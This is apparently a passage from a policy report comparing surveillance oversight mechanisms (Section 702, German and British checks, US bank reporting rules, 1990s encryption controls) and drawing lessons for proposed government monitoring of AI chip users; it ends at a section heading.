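The analyst does not need a warrant, because the court approves the programme once a year rather than each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify to the court which kinds of intelligence they want, at present information on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. They also submit rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the results. The court reviews these rules and how well the agencies have followed them.

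The analyst must then have reason to believe that the broker is not an American, is outside the United States and is likely to have information of an approved kind. The analyst records the reasons, and Justice Department lawyers review the decision afterwards. The government orders the email provider to hand over the broker's messages. According to ODNI, Section 702 had about 349,823 targets in 2025. The older procedure, which requires an individual court order, had 606 targets, 49 of them Americans.

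Now suppose a machinery dealer in Chicago writes to the broker. The government collects that message too. The law forbids it to target the dealer, or to target the broker as a pretext for reading the dealer's mail, but it may keep what it collects incidentally. An intelligence report would normally replace the dealer's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person".

The NSA shares some of the raw messages with the CIA, the National Counterterrorism Center and the FBI. The FBI receives only the messages of targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. These made up 3.02 per cent of targets in 2025, or roughly 10,600. An FBI agent can search these messages for the Chicago dealer's email address and read whatever the dealer wrote to any of those targets.

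Critics call this a "backdoor search", because the agent would need a warrant to demand the same messages from the dealer's own account. The government replies that the search collects nothing new. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and keep the search narrow. Since April 2024 the law has also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve the search first.

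The programme is clearly useful to the government. According to PCLOB's staff, information the NSA collected under Section 702 contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. That figure measures how much officials rely on the programme, but it does not show what they would lose if FBI agents needed a warrant to search the data for information about Americans.

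### The FBI's searches for Americans

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) traces the misuse of these searches. Justice Department auditors found no significant problems for several years, but from about 2016 they found more and more searches that lacked a proper reason. Agents ran many of them in "batch jobs", which put a whole list of names through the database at once.

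In October 2018 the secret court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. It drew on arguments from outside lawyers made available by the 2015 act. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, an appeals court upheld the ruling because the FBI had kept inadequate records. The government did not publish the 138-page opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2019) until a year after the judge wrote it.

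The FBI then made agents give a reason for each search on an American, but it let them pick the reason from a menu, and the abuses continued. In 2020 and 2021 agents improperly searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent". EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) summarises a further inspector general's report, which found that the FBI and Justice Department lawyers disagreed over what counted as a proper search, and that poor communication between them delayed reports of violations to the court.

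The 2018 ruling was the fourth major opinion in ten years to document substantial violations. For that reason, the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, rejected the view that the system had worked because auditors found the violations, a judge condemned them and the public eventually read about them.

The table gives the number of FBI searches for Americans in each reporting year, which runs from December to November. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from ODNI and the 2022 figure comes from PCLOB. The earlier figures come from the intelligence director's reports, as quoted in NTD's *FBI Warrantless Searches of Americans Dropped 96 Percent in 2022* (2023) and the Dayton Daily News.

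| Year | Searches | Main changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Menu of reasons, introduced in 2019, still in use |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Agents must opt in to search Section 702 data; lawyers approve large batches; agents write their own reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve searches on politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated mistakes; lawyers approve every batch |
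| 2024 | 5,518 | New act requires approval of every search on an American and bans most searches for evidence of ordinary crime |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the act |

Most of the fall in searches happened within 2021. Until that summer, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the agent opted out, so many agents searched it without realising. The FBI reversed the default in June and August. PCLOB counts 3,171,012 searches in the first half of the year and 223,041 in the second, a fall of 93 per cent. These figures include repeated searches for the same term, so they add up to more than the yearly figure in the table.

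That overstates the effect of the new default. According to CyberScoop's *FBI queries for Americans’ digital data drops*, about 1.9 million searches in the first half of 2021 came from one investigation of foreign hackers who were attacking critical infrastructure. Without them, the fall is about 82 per cent. In June the FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, so the two changes overlap, and the inspector general did not try to measure their effects separately. The default is still the best explanation for most of the fall, because it stopped searches that agents had never meant to run.

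It cannot explain why the count kept falling after 2022. Approval of every search probably contributed to the 90 per cent drop in 2024, although the reporting year began more than four months before the act. PCLOB's staff mention less welcome causes, including paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment for honest mistakes. Officials told the inspector general that agents might now be missing threats, though their evidence was anecdotal.

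A smaller count also does not prove that the remaining searches are proper. The best evidence comes from Justice Department lawyers, who reviewed all 9,089 searches that the FBI labelled as about Americans in the year after the act. They found that 68 lacked a proper basis, 37 of them because of typing errors. This is a great improvement on 2022, when the FBI ran an estimated 8,000 or more improper searches, according to *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), a brief from the digital-rights group CDT.

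But the lawyers could review only the searches they knew about. According to the Brennan Center, they learned in August 2024 of a "filtering" tool that let agents look for Americans without anyone counting or tracking the searches. PCLOB's staff think the added privacy risk was probably minimal, because the tool mostly sorted results that an agent had already retrieved. Even so, the figure for 2024 may be too low, and the overseers missed the tool for months after Congress ordered them to audit every search for Americans.

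The most sensitive searches, those on politicians, journalists, religious leaders and similar subjects, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Searches in most of these categories need approval from the FBI's deputy director, and the act bars political appointees from the approval process. Dan Bongino, who had never been a career FBI employee, became deputy director in March 2025. The FBI told the inspector general that he did not count as a political appointee because it had hired him through the process it uses for career executives. The inspector general found no violation of the ban, but Bongino declined to be interviewed.

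### What an approval rate hides

From 1979 to 2012 the secret US surveillance court refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications, about one in 3,000. Critics take this as proof that the court approves whatever the government wants.

The rate leaves out applications that the government changes or withdraws after hearing the court's doubts. Judge Walton told the Senate in 2013 that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially before the court ruled. In February 2025 the court refused to let the agencies use Section 702 against drug traffickers until they tightened their rules on Americans' information. The government revised the rules, and the court approved them 48 days later. A month before that refusal, the court had rejected an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause.

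The approval rate also doesn't show whether the applications were accurate. The Justice Department's inspector general found serious failures in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and one FBI lawyer had altered an email relevant to them. The inspector general then sampled other cases and, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020), found problems in all 29 applications he examined. The department later said that only two of the errors were material and that neither undermined the case for surveillance. But the judges had approved all 29 without knowing about any of the errors, because a judge who hears only one side can spot a weak argument more easily than a false or missing fact.

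Defendants would look for such mistakes, but few get the chance. In 2025, the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it would use FISA information. Agron Hasbajrami, whom the FBI arrested in 2011 for trying to support terrorists, learned about the Section 702 evidence only after he had pleaded guilty. More than thirteen years after his arrest, his appeal led a federal judge to rule that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for his messages, but she still allowed the evidence.

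### The lapse of 2026

The 2024 act extended Section 702 only until April 2026. As that date approached, members of both parties demanded that the FBI be required to get a warrant for its searches. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes an overnight standoff that ended in a ten-day extension. Congress later extended the deadline to 12 June.

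Early on 5 June, a Senate vote to advance an extension of Section 702 failed when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House rejected a short extension on 11 June, and Section 702 expired the next day.

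Privacy was only part of the reason. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that he could not get passed. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reports that many members of Congress also objected to his choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was a housing regulator who had accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud. The sunset clause let legislators refuse to renew a power because they distrusted the person who would hold it, which no court could have done.

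The Electronic Frontier Foundation celebrated Section 702's expiry in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026), but collection can continue until March 2027 whatever Congress does, because the secret court renewed its yearly approval on 17 March. The judge also objected to the agencies' filtering tools. The public knows this only because *The New York Times* reported it in April (The American Prospect, 2026). The government had 180 days to review the ruling for publication, until mid-September, which was three months after Congress had to vote.

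Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, were pushing in November to renew Section 702 before the newly elected Congress took office, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

Congress debated these issues with a weakened privacy board. In 2023 a majority of the board had recommended requiring court approval of searches for Americans. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the three Democrats, leaving the board without a quorum. Its only remaining member, Beth Williams, had dissented from the 2023 recommendation. Two of the dismissed members sued and won in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. The staff could produce its April 2026 report only because the full board had approved the project in December 2024, and no quorum voted on the findings.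 The report's figures are useful, but it gives little indication of what an independent board would have recommended.

### Buying what would need a warrant

American agencies can avoid most of these rules by buying data. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers resell this data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of location records from a phone company. Several agencies concluded that the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy.

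The Defense Intelligence Agency has admitted buying phone location data, and the NSA has admitted buying records of Americans' internet use. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of its agencies had bought location data without following privacy rules, and that one official had used it to track co-workers. A panel that advised the director of national intelligence warned that such data could help someone blackmail, stalk or harass people.

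No court has to approve these purchases, and the yearly transparency reports do not count them. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to require a warrant or court order for many of them, but the Senate never voted on it and it expired with that Congress. This lack of oversight matters more as AI makes large, messy data sets easier to analyse, and some proposals to limit the government's use of AI on citizens would restrict the practice.

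The same problem could arise in AI monitoring. Even if a law forbade an agency to demand customer records from companies that rent out AI chips, the agency might still buy similar information from a broker.

### Germany: rights for foreigners and a council of judges

Snowden's documents led the Bundestag to open an inquiry in 2014. It learned that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had for years used search terms supplied by the NSA, some aimed at European governments and companies. The government responded in 2016 with a law that mostly authorised what the BND was already doing.

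Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists challenged this law in the Constitutional Court. They could not prove that the BND had read their messages, but the German judges, unlike the American Supreme Court, required them to show only that the surveillance had probably affected them.

In May 2020 the court ruled that the constitution's protection of private communication and the press binds German officials even when they spy on foreigners abroad. The BND could continue strategic surveillance, but only for defined purposes, with protection for journalists and their sources, and under independent oversight with the powers of a court. Intelligence services often refuse to show overseers information from foreign partners because the partners forbid them to share it. The court required that the new overseers be able to see it.

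Parliament created the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022. Six experienced federal judges, who serve for twelve years, decide whether the BND's bulk surveillance orders are legal before the orders take effect, and their decisions bind the BND. A separate branch of the council inspects how the BND carries out the orders. This addresses the weakness that Manfred Walter found after the Traube affair, when parliamentary overseers depended on the agencies for information.

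The German case, which covered only the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad, took about two and a half years from complaint to judgment, much less than Hasbajrami's. In 2024 the Constitutional Court found that a separate law on intercepting international messages to and from Germany was also partly unconstitutional, and gave parliament until the end of 2026 to fix it. The new council's work is almost entirely secret, so outsiders have little evidence of how often it refuses a request. Reporters Without Borders has challenged the law that created the council, arguing that the law still protects journalists too little.

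### Britain: the double lock

Snowden also revealed that GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, was copying huge amounts of traffic from undersea cables. At the time a minister could authorise this alone. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 introduced the "double lock", which requires a minister to decide that a warrant is necessary and proportionate and a senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, to approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and the judge has up to three working days to review the decision.

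In the double lock, the minister answers to parliament and knows what the intelligence is for, while the judge has no political interest in the result. But both depend on what the agency tells them. In early 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, admitted to the commissioner that it had stored intercepted data for years without proper controls on who could copy it or when to delete it. Some people inside MI5 had known since 2016. Meanwhile, judges had approved warrants relying on MI5's assurances that it handled the data lawfully. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law and that the Home Office had failed to ask obvious questions.

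British commissioners also publish errors, in more detail than American agencies do. For 2015, the commissioner counted 1,199 mistakes in requests for communications data, mostly by police, out of about 760,000 items obtained. That rate was only 0.16 per cent, but he investigated 23 of the mistakes as serious, including cases in which police went to the homes of people unconnected to the crime because of a wrong internet address.

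Big Brother Watch and other groups had challenged the older British system at the European Court of Human Rights in 2013. In May 2021 the court held that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have safeguards at every stage. Britain's former system lacked three of them. A minister rather than an independent body authorised the interception, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and nobody had to approve terms that identified a particular person. A judge who dissented in part warned that the ruling would open the way to mass surveillance in Europe.

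By the time the judgment came, nearly eight years after the complaint, the 2016 act had replaced the condemned system and dealt with the first flaw. The court's list is still useful for judging Section 702. The American program would have trouble meeting its standards because a court approves categories and rules in advance, but no independent body approves the targets.

### Six checks compared

The table sets out what each kind of check found in the three countries, what it missed and how long it took.

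| Check | What it caught | What it missed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | Weak requests, such as the American drug-trafficking rules | Bulk phone records, which the court approved; errors in applications; MI5's false assurances | Days to weeks |
| An opponent in court | Bulk phone records; Germany's BND law; Britain's older interception system | Surveillance that nobody affected knows about | 2 to 13 years |
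| Inspection afterwards | The FBI's improper searches; MI5's data handling | The FBI's filtering tool, at first; whether a whole programme is lawful | About 5 years from the first FBI warnings to an effective fix |
| Publication | The rise in sensitive searches; police errors in Britain | Purchases from data brokers; rulings still under review | 6 months to a year |
| Sunset clause | Forced Congress to reform Section 702 in 2018 and 2024 | Congress renewed it unchanged in 2012, and collection could outlast the lapse of 2026 | 2 to 6 years |
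| Leaks and break-ins | COINTELPRO; Bush's surveillance; bulk phone records | Anything that nobody leaks | 4 to 15 years |

Official overseers mostly found agencies breaking a programme's rules, while leaks mostly revealed that the programme itself was unlawful or much larger than the public knew. Good auditors at an AI agency would therefore probably catch an official who looked up a company without a reason, but they would be less likely to catch a secret legal interpretation that extended a power over a few large training runs to everyone who rents a chip. Publishing legal interpretations promptly would help, and would not require the agency to reveal whom it is investigating.

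Leaks are a poor safeguard against surveillance abuse. They come late, they can expose legitimate secrets, and the leaker risks prison. The record includes only the abuses that were exposed, so the number that stayed hidden is unknown.

A register of large AI developers has one advantage over Section 702. The companies would know that the government was monitoring them, and they could afford lawyers to challenge the monitoring from the first day. Their customers would be in much the same position as the Chicago dealer. If the agency collected records of who uses the chips, the users would need somebody to argue for them in a court they could not attend.

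## Financial reporting: what happens when private firms must watch their customers

The FBI could read the Chicago dealer's messages because the government had collected them. With bank records, the government leaves most of the collecting to the banks, which must watch their own customers and report on them. These know-your-customer rules are the model for proposals that cloud companies check who rents their AI chips. The rules are more than fifty years old, so there is plenty of evidence on how they affect firms and their customers.

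### From a cash deposit to a police search

Carole Hinders ran a small, cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and usually deposited less than $10,000 at a time. In 2013 tax agents seized almost $33,000 from her bank account. They suspected her only of "structuring", which means keeping deposits small to avoid a bank report and is a crime even when the money was earned legally. The government dropped the case in late 2014, after *The New York Times* had written about her. In 2017 the tax authority's inspector general found that the money was legal in about nine out of ten similar seizures it reviewed.

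Under American rules, a bank records each new customer's name, date of birth, address and identity number. If the customer is a company, the bank also asks who owns it. Software then flags payments that match suspicious patterns, such as a series of cash deposits just under $10,000. An employee reviews each alert and either dismisses it or recommends a suspicious activity report, which banks must file for suspicious transactions above $5,000. The bank normally has 30 days to file and may not tell the customer. It must also file a currency transaction report for cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, even if nothing looks wrong.

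The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Police can search its database by name without a warrant. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports, and 464 agencies had access to its search tool (FinCEN, 2026). Officials ran about 63.9 million searches. Federal agencies that have the data in their own systems ran all but 2.5 million of them.

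FinCEN has controlled these copies poorly, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026). By 2019 FinCEN had given complete copies to 11 agencies, where about 35,000 people could use them. It had no record of why it began sharing the whole database, and it never checked whether the agencies still needed it. FinCEN accepted the criticism and now plans to reassess each agency every five years. No court approves searches of bank reports, whereas Congress and a court forced the FBI to justify its searches for Americans in Section 702 data.

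### The third-party doctrine

Despite its name, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records on their customers and report some transactions to the government. The Supreme Court upheld the reporting rules in 1974 and decided a broader case about bank records in 1976. Treasury agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an illegal whiskey still in Georgia and obtained his records from two banks, using subpoenas that no judge had approved. The banks did not tell him.

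In *United States v. Miller* the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not protect Miller's bank records. It reasoned that he had voluntarily given the information to his banks and so took the risk that they would pass it on. Lawyers call this principle the third-party doctrine. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that the choice is hardly voluntary because nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account. In 1978 Congress gave customers some protection, including a right to be notified of many government requests for their records, but it exempted the reports that banks must file.

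The court extended the doctrine to dialled phone numbers in 1979, and the government later relied on that ruling to defend the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. *Carpenter* made an exception for phone location records in 2018 but left *Miller* in place. A rule that makes a company collect information about its customers therefore creates records that officials can often obtain without a warrant. A cloud company's list of who rented which chips would probably fall under *Miller*.

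The duty to report later grew, and the Cato Institute identifies a 1992 law as perhaps the most important change because it let the Treasury require banks to report their suspicions. Banks had mainly kept records and reported large cash transactions, but now they had to judge their customers' behaviour. The law also protected them from lawsuits by the people they reported.

The rules spread abroad through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 and which issued its 40 Recommendations in 1990. According to *Deep Impact?*, a study by the British security think tank RUSI, FATF requires governments to apply the recommendations through national law. No treaty obliges countries to comply, but FATF publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks treat those countries as risky.

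### Why banks report too much

A simplified calculation explains most of a bank's behaviour. Suppose a report costs $200 in staff time, and a bank that fails to report a criminal payment has a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 million fine. Each unreported criminal payment then costs the bank $10,000 on average. The bank saves money by reporting any payment with more than a 2 per cent chance of being criminal, because 2 per cent of $10,000 is $200. About 49 out of 50 payments just above that threshold are innocent.

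If regulators double the fine, the reporting threshold falls to 1 per cent, and the additional reports are the least informative. The bank's calculation leaves out the harm to innocent customers. The economist Előd Takáts made a fuller version of this argument in 2007 and compared the banks to the boy who cried wolf, because many weak reports make the strong ones harder to find.

Real fines can be much larger. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN, after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. A bank faces no comparable penalty for reporting innocent people. Suspicious activity reports rose by about 12 per cent between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, though some of the increase may reflect more fraud.

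Stronger evidence comes from a rule that lets banks stop filing cash reports on certain low-risk customers. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, large banks seldom used these exemptions because they found it cheaper and less risky to file the reports. One large bank recorded the identity of anyone making a cash transaction of $500 or more, in case several added up to more than $10,000 in a day.

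Government rules can also directly require useless reports. Cannabis is legal in many American states but not under federal law, so banks routinely file reports on cannabis businesses. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) notes that in roughly 80 per cent of these reports, the bank identifies nothing suspicious beyond the nature of the business.

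Inflation has made the problem worse. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972 and has never raised it. GAO calculates that it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept pace with prices, so its real value has fallen to less than a seventh of the original without any vote or public decision. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90 per cent of cash reports every year since 2014. A rule that required cloud companies to report jobs above a fixed amount of compute could expand in the same way, because chips get cheaper and ordinary customers would eventually exceed the threshold.

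### What the reports achieve

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) judged the worldwide system mainly by how much criminal money governments recover. He estimated that authorities intercept about $3 billion of roughly $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, or 0.1 per cent, while the rules cost banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, about $100 for every dollar recovered (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud*, 2021).

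Pol concedes that the data are poor and that his findings "cannot be definitive". His $3 trillion estimate of criminal income is the weakest figure, since nobody can measure such income directly. But even if the true amount were only a tenth of that, governments would be recovering just 1 per cent of it. A more serious problem is that his measure leaves out other possible benefits, such as convicting criminals and deterring crimes whose proceeds would be hard to hide.

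A review by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter covers some of what Pol leaves out. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), they found no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. Successful deterrence should have made it more expensive, so this counts against the system. They put the system's worldwide cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But they did find that the reports help police build cases against criminals who make large sums.

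Police had used FinCEN's own system to open only about 5.4 per cent of the 167 million cash reports that firms filed between 2014 and 2023. That figure excludes agencies that keep copies of the reports in their own systems. When GAO included those agencies for 2023, it found that police had opened less than 3 per cent of the ten years' reports during that year.

An unopened report may still be useful, because investigators can't know in advance which names they will need. In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access, an estimated 91 per cent considered cash reports important to their work. But about 90 per cent could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 per cent could have done so about as efficiently. The case for collecting suspicious activity reports is therefore stronger than the case for collecting cash reports at the present threshold.

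Police also argue that the cash reports deter criminals. Officials from most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it. Many added that this makes criminals easier to catch, because banks notice the small deposits. Banks reported more than 900,000 suspected cases of structuring a year between 2019 and 2023. Some of these cases surely involved criminals, but the number also includes people who, like Hinders, deposited honest money in small amounts. Nobody has measured how many crimes the threshold prevents.

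The best evidence for the system comes from the criminal division of the IRS, the American tax authority. It reports that 11.7 per cent of the investigations it opened in the 2025 fiscal year began with a bank filing, nearly all of them with a suspicious activity report. Only about 1 per cent began with a cash report. The division also points out that almost 89 per cent of its investigations had a bank filing on the main suspect, but this is weaker evidence because firms and individuals file almost 29 million reports of all kinds a year, and many innocent people would appear in them too.

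The share of active FBI investigations linked to suspicious activity or cash reports varies a lot by type of crime. FinCEN reports that it was 47.6 per cent for organised drug crime but only 15.1 per cent for international terrorism.

A FinCEN survey found that 91 per cent of users considered the data valuable, but only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. The Cato Institute (2026) accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by withholding data that outsiders need to evaluate the system.

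### Customers that banks drop

A bank can avoid the cost of watching a risky customer by closing the account. If a money-transfer company brings in $5,000 a year in fees but costs $8,000 a year to monitor, the bank loses money on it even if the company has done nothing wrong. Banks call closing such accounts "de-risking", and they often do it to whole categories of customer.

In 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of the companies that sent them. Somalia had almost no formal banks, and many families lived on money from relatives abroad. Nazzari and Reuter describe banks cutting ties with entire poor countries for similar reasons, and report that South Sudan has struggled to obtain international finance because it cannot meet the task force's standards.

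Charities that work in war zones have the same problem. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, and only about 6 per cent had lost an account.

Customers often cannot find out why a bank dropped them, because the bank is not allowed to reveal that it filed a report. This secrecy also makes political bias hard to detect. In 2023 the British politician Nigel Farage used data-protection law to obtain internal papers showing that Coutts, the private bank that had closed his account, had considered his political views as well as the commercial value of his business. The head of Coutts's parent company resigned, but most people who lose an account do not have Farage's fame or access to newspapers.

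### Leaks and political misuse

In 2020 journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports, which covered over $2 trillion in transactions. Natalie Edwards, a FinCEN official, had given them to a reporter, and a judge later sentenced her to six months in prison. The reports showed that large banks had kept moving money for clients they had reported. Filing a report protects a bank legally, but the payment may still go through.

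The leak served a public interest, but it also exposed suspicions about people who had not been charged with a crime. Two years earlier, an analyst at the tax authority had leaked reports on Donald Trump's lawyer, Michael Cohen. Both leakers had legitimate access, as do tens of thousands of others.

Some governments have used the rules against their critics. In 2019 Russian investigators opened a money-laundering case against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation and froze its accounts. In 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the transactions of dozens of journalists and civil society groups. Russia had few working checks on its government, so it would probably have found another pretext. In Serbia, which still held contested elections, the rules gave officials a lawful-looking way to examine the finances of people who were investigating them.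 The task force acknowledged the general problem, and in 2023 it revised its standard on charities to discourage excessive controls.

Established democracies have also used banks against protesters. In February 2022 the Canadian government invoked emergency powers to end a truckers' blockade, and banks froze more than 200 accounts without court orders. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the government had acted unlawfully, long after the banks had unfrozen the accounts. In the United States, a Republican-led House subcommittee reported in 2024 that after the attack on the Capitol, FinCEN had sent banks suggestions to search payments for terms such as "Trump" and "MAGA". The subcommittee was partisan, but bank software can search for any word an official suggests.

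### American changes in 2025 and 2026

Congress voted in 2021 to create a register of companies' real owners, because criminals hide money behind anonymous firms. FinCEN began collecting the information in 2024, but in March 2025, under President Trump, it exempted all American companies. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) reports that the exemption cut the number of covered entities from about 32.5 million to about 124,000. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information that Americans had already filed.

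GAO warned that American shell companies can pose significant risks, and the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports a complaint from the bankers' association that banks cannot identify the owners of risky firms on their own. Privacy advocates can take some comfort from the reversal, since governments have rarely given up a database of this size. But an executive bureau used regulation to remove more than 99 per cent of the entities from a register that Congress had ordered, and officials may be able to widen a monitoring scheme in the same way.

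FinCEN relaxed other rules as well. *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agency dropped plans to monitor services that hide the origin of cryptocurrency, and a 2020 proposal on privately held crypto wallets. In November it abandoned a plan to lower a record-keeping threshold for some international transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (EconoTimes, 2026). It also proposed to stop requiring banks to recheck a company's ownership each time the company opens another account, which happens about 5.46 million times a year, according to *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026).

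Near the Mexican border, however, the government has increased monitoring. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that certain money-transfer and similar businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions from $1,000. The law firm Orrick (2026) summarises a FinCEN analysis of reports on suspected human smuggling. The warning signs included transfers along known migration routes and, in 59 per cent of the reports from money services businesses, a relationship between sender and recipient that the firm could not verify. Many migrants who send money to relatives also fit that description. The administration has reduced monitoring of company owners while increasing it for people who use cash near the border, so who bears the burden depends partly on whom the government of the day wants to watch.

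Two proposals address over-reporting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department might raise the reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). In April FinCEN had proposed that regulators concentrate on significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). In the earlier calculation, FinCEN's proposal would reduce the expected fine for a single missed payment. If that fine fell from $10,000 to $4,000, a bank would report only payments with more than a 5 per cent chance of being criminal. It would file fewer useless reports but miss some real crimes.

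Even then, a bank would pay nothing for reporting an innocent person. Takáts suggested charging a fee for each report, and in his example a $200 fee would raise the threshold for reporting from 2 to 4 per cent. The fee would discourage some good reports too, so regulators would have to set it carefully. They could also tell banks which reports police found useful, which banks now rarely learn. A cloud company under a similar duty would have even more reason to over-report, because missing one customer who was building a weapon could ruin it, while wrongly reporting a student would cost it almost nothing.

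## Letting a technology spread: encryption in the 1990s and open-weight AI now

Governments can make banks watch their customers because most money passes through a bank, but people can share published software without going through an intermediary like that. American officials ran into this problem with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. They tried for years to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad and mostly gave up in 2000. Like encryption software, an open-weight model is a file that anyone can copy, so the episode is the obvious precedent for letting AI spread.

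### Export controls

For much of the 1990s, American law classed encryption as a munition. Companies could sell any encryption at home, but they needed a State Department licence to sell strong products abroad. For mass-market software sold abroad, officials normally approved only keys of up to 40 bits.

The longer an encryption key is, the longer an eavesdropper needs to guess it. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and every extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, recovered the 40-bit key protecting a message from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations. The version Netscape sold to Americans had 128-bit keys. The same machines would have needed 2⁸⁸ times as long to find one of those, far longer than the age of the universe.

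The controls left foreign customers of American firms with security that one person could break, and they did not keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. His supporters printed the program's code in books, which the rules allowed anyone to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

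### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. Telephone makers would install Clipper, an NSA-designed chip with much stronger encryption than exportable products had, and the government would keep a copy of every chip's key.

When two people made a call, their phones would agree on a fresh key for that conversation. Each chip would also transmit this key in an encrypted packet that the chip's own permanent key could open. The government would split each permanent key between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office of the Treasury. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would collect both parts, open the packet and listen to the call.

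Neither office could open a call alone, so Clipper was an early attempt at what Bostrom calls structured transparency. But both offices belonged to the executive branch, so a president who wanted to abuse the system would have needed only his own subordinates' cooperation.

Clipper was voluntary, and few people adopted it. AT&T built a telephone device around the chip and sold most of them to the government. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the plan, and foreign buyers had no reason to want a phone whose keys were held by the US government. The NSA kept the algorithm secret, which stopped outside experts from checking it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the part that gave the police access. The project had ended by 1996.

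A voluntary scheme also had a gap, because careful criminals would buy something else. Officials could close it only by forbidding the alternatives, and some tried. In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, asked Congress for rules on encryption inside the United States, and a House committee approved a bill requiring that police be able to read anything encrypted with a product sold there. The bill failed, but within four years a compromise meant to protect privacy had led to a proposed ban on all encryption the police couldn't read. This is a reason to ask what the sponsors of any voluntary AI control will want when people avoid it.

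### How the controls ended

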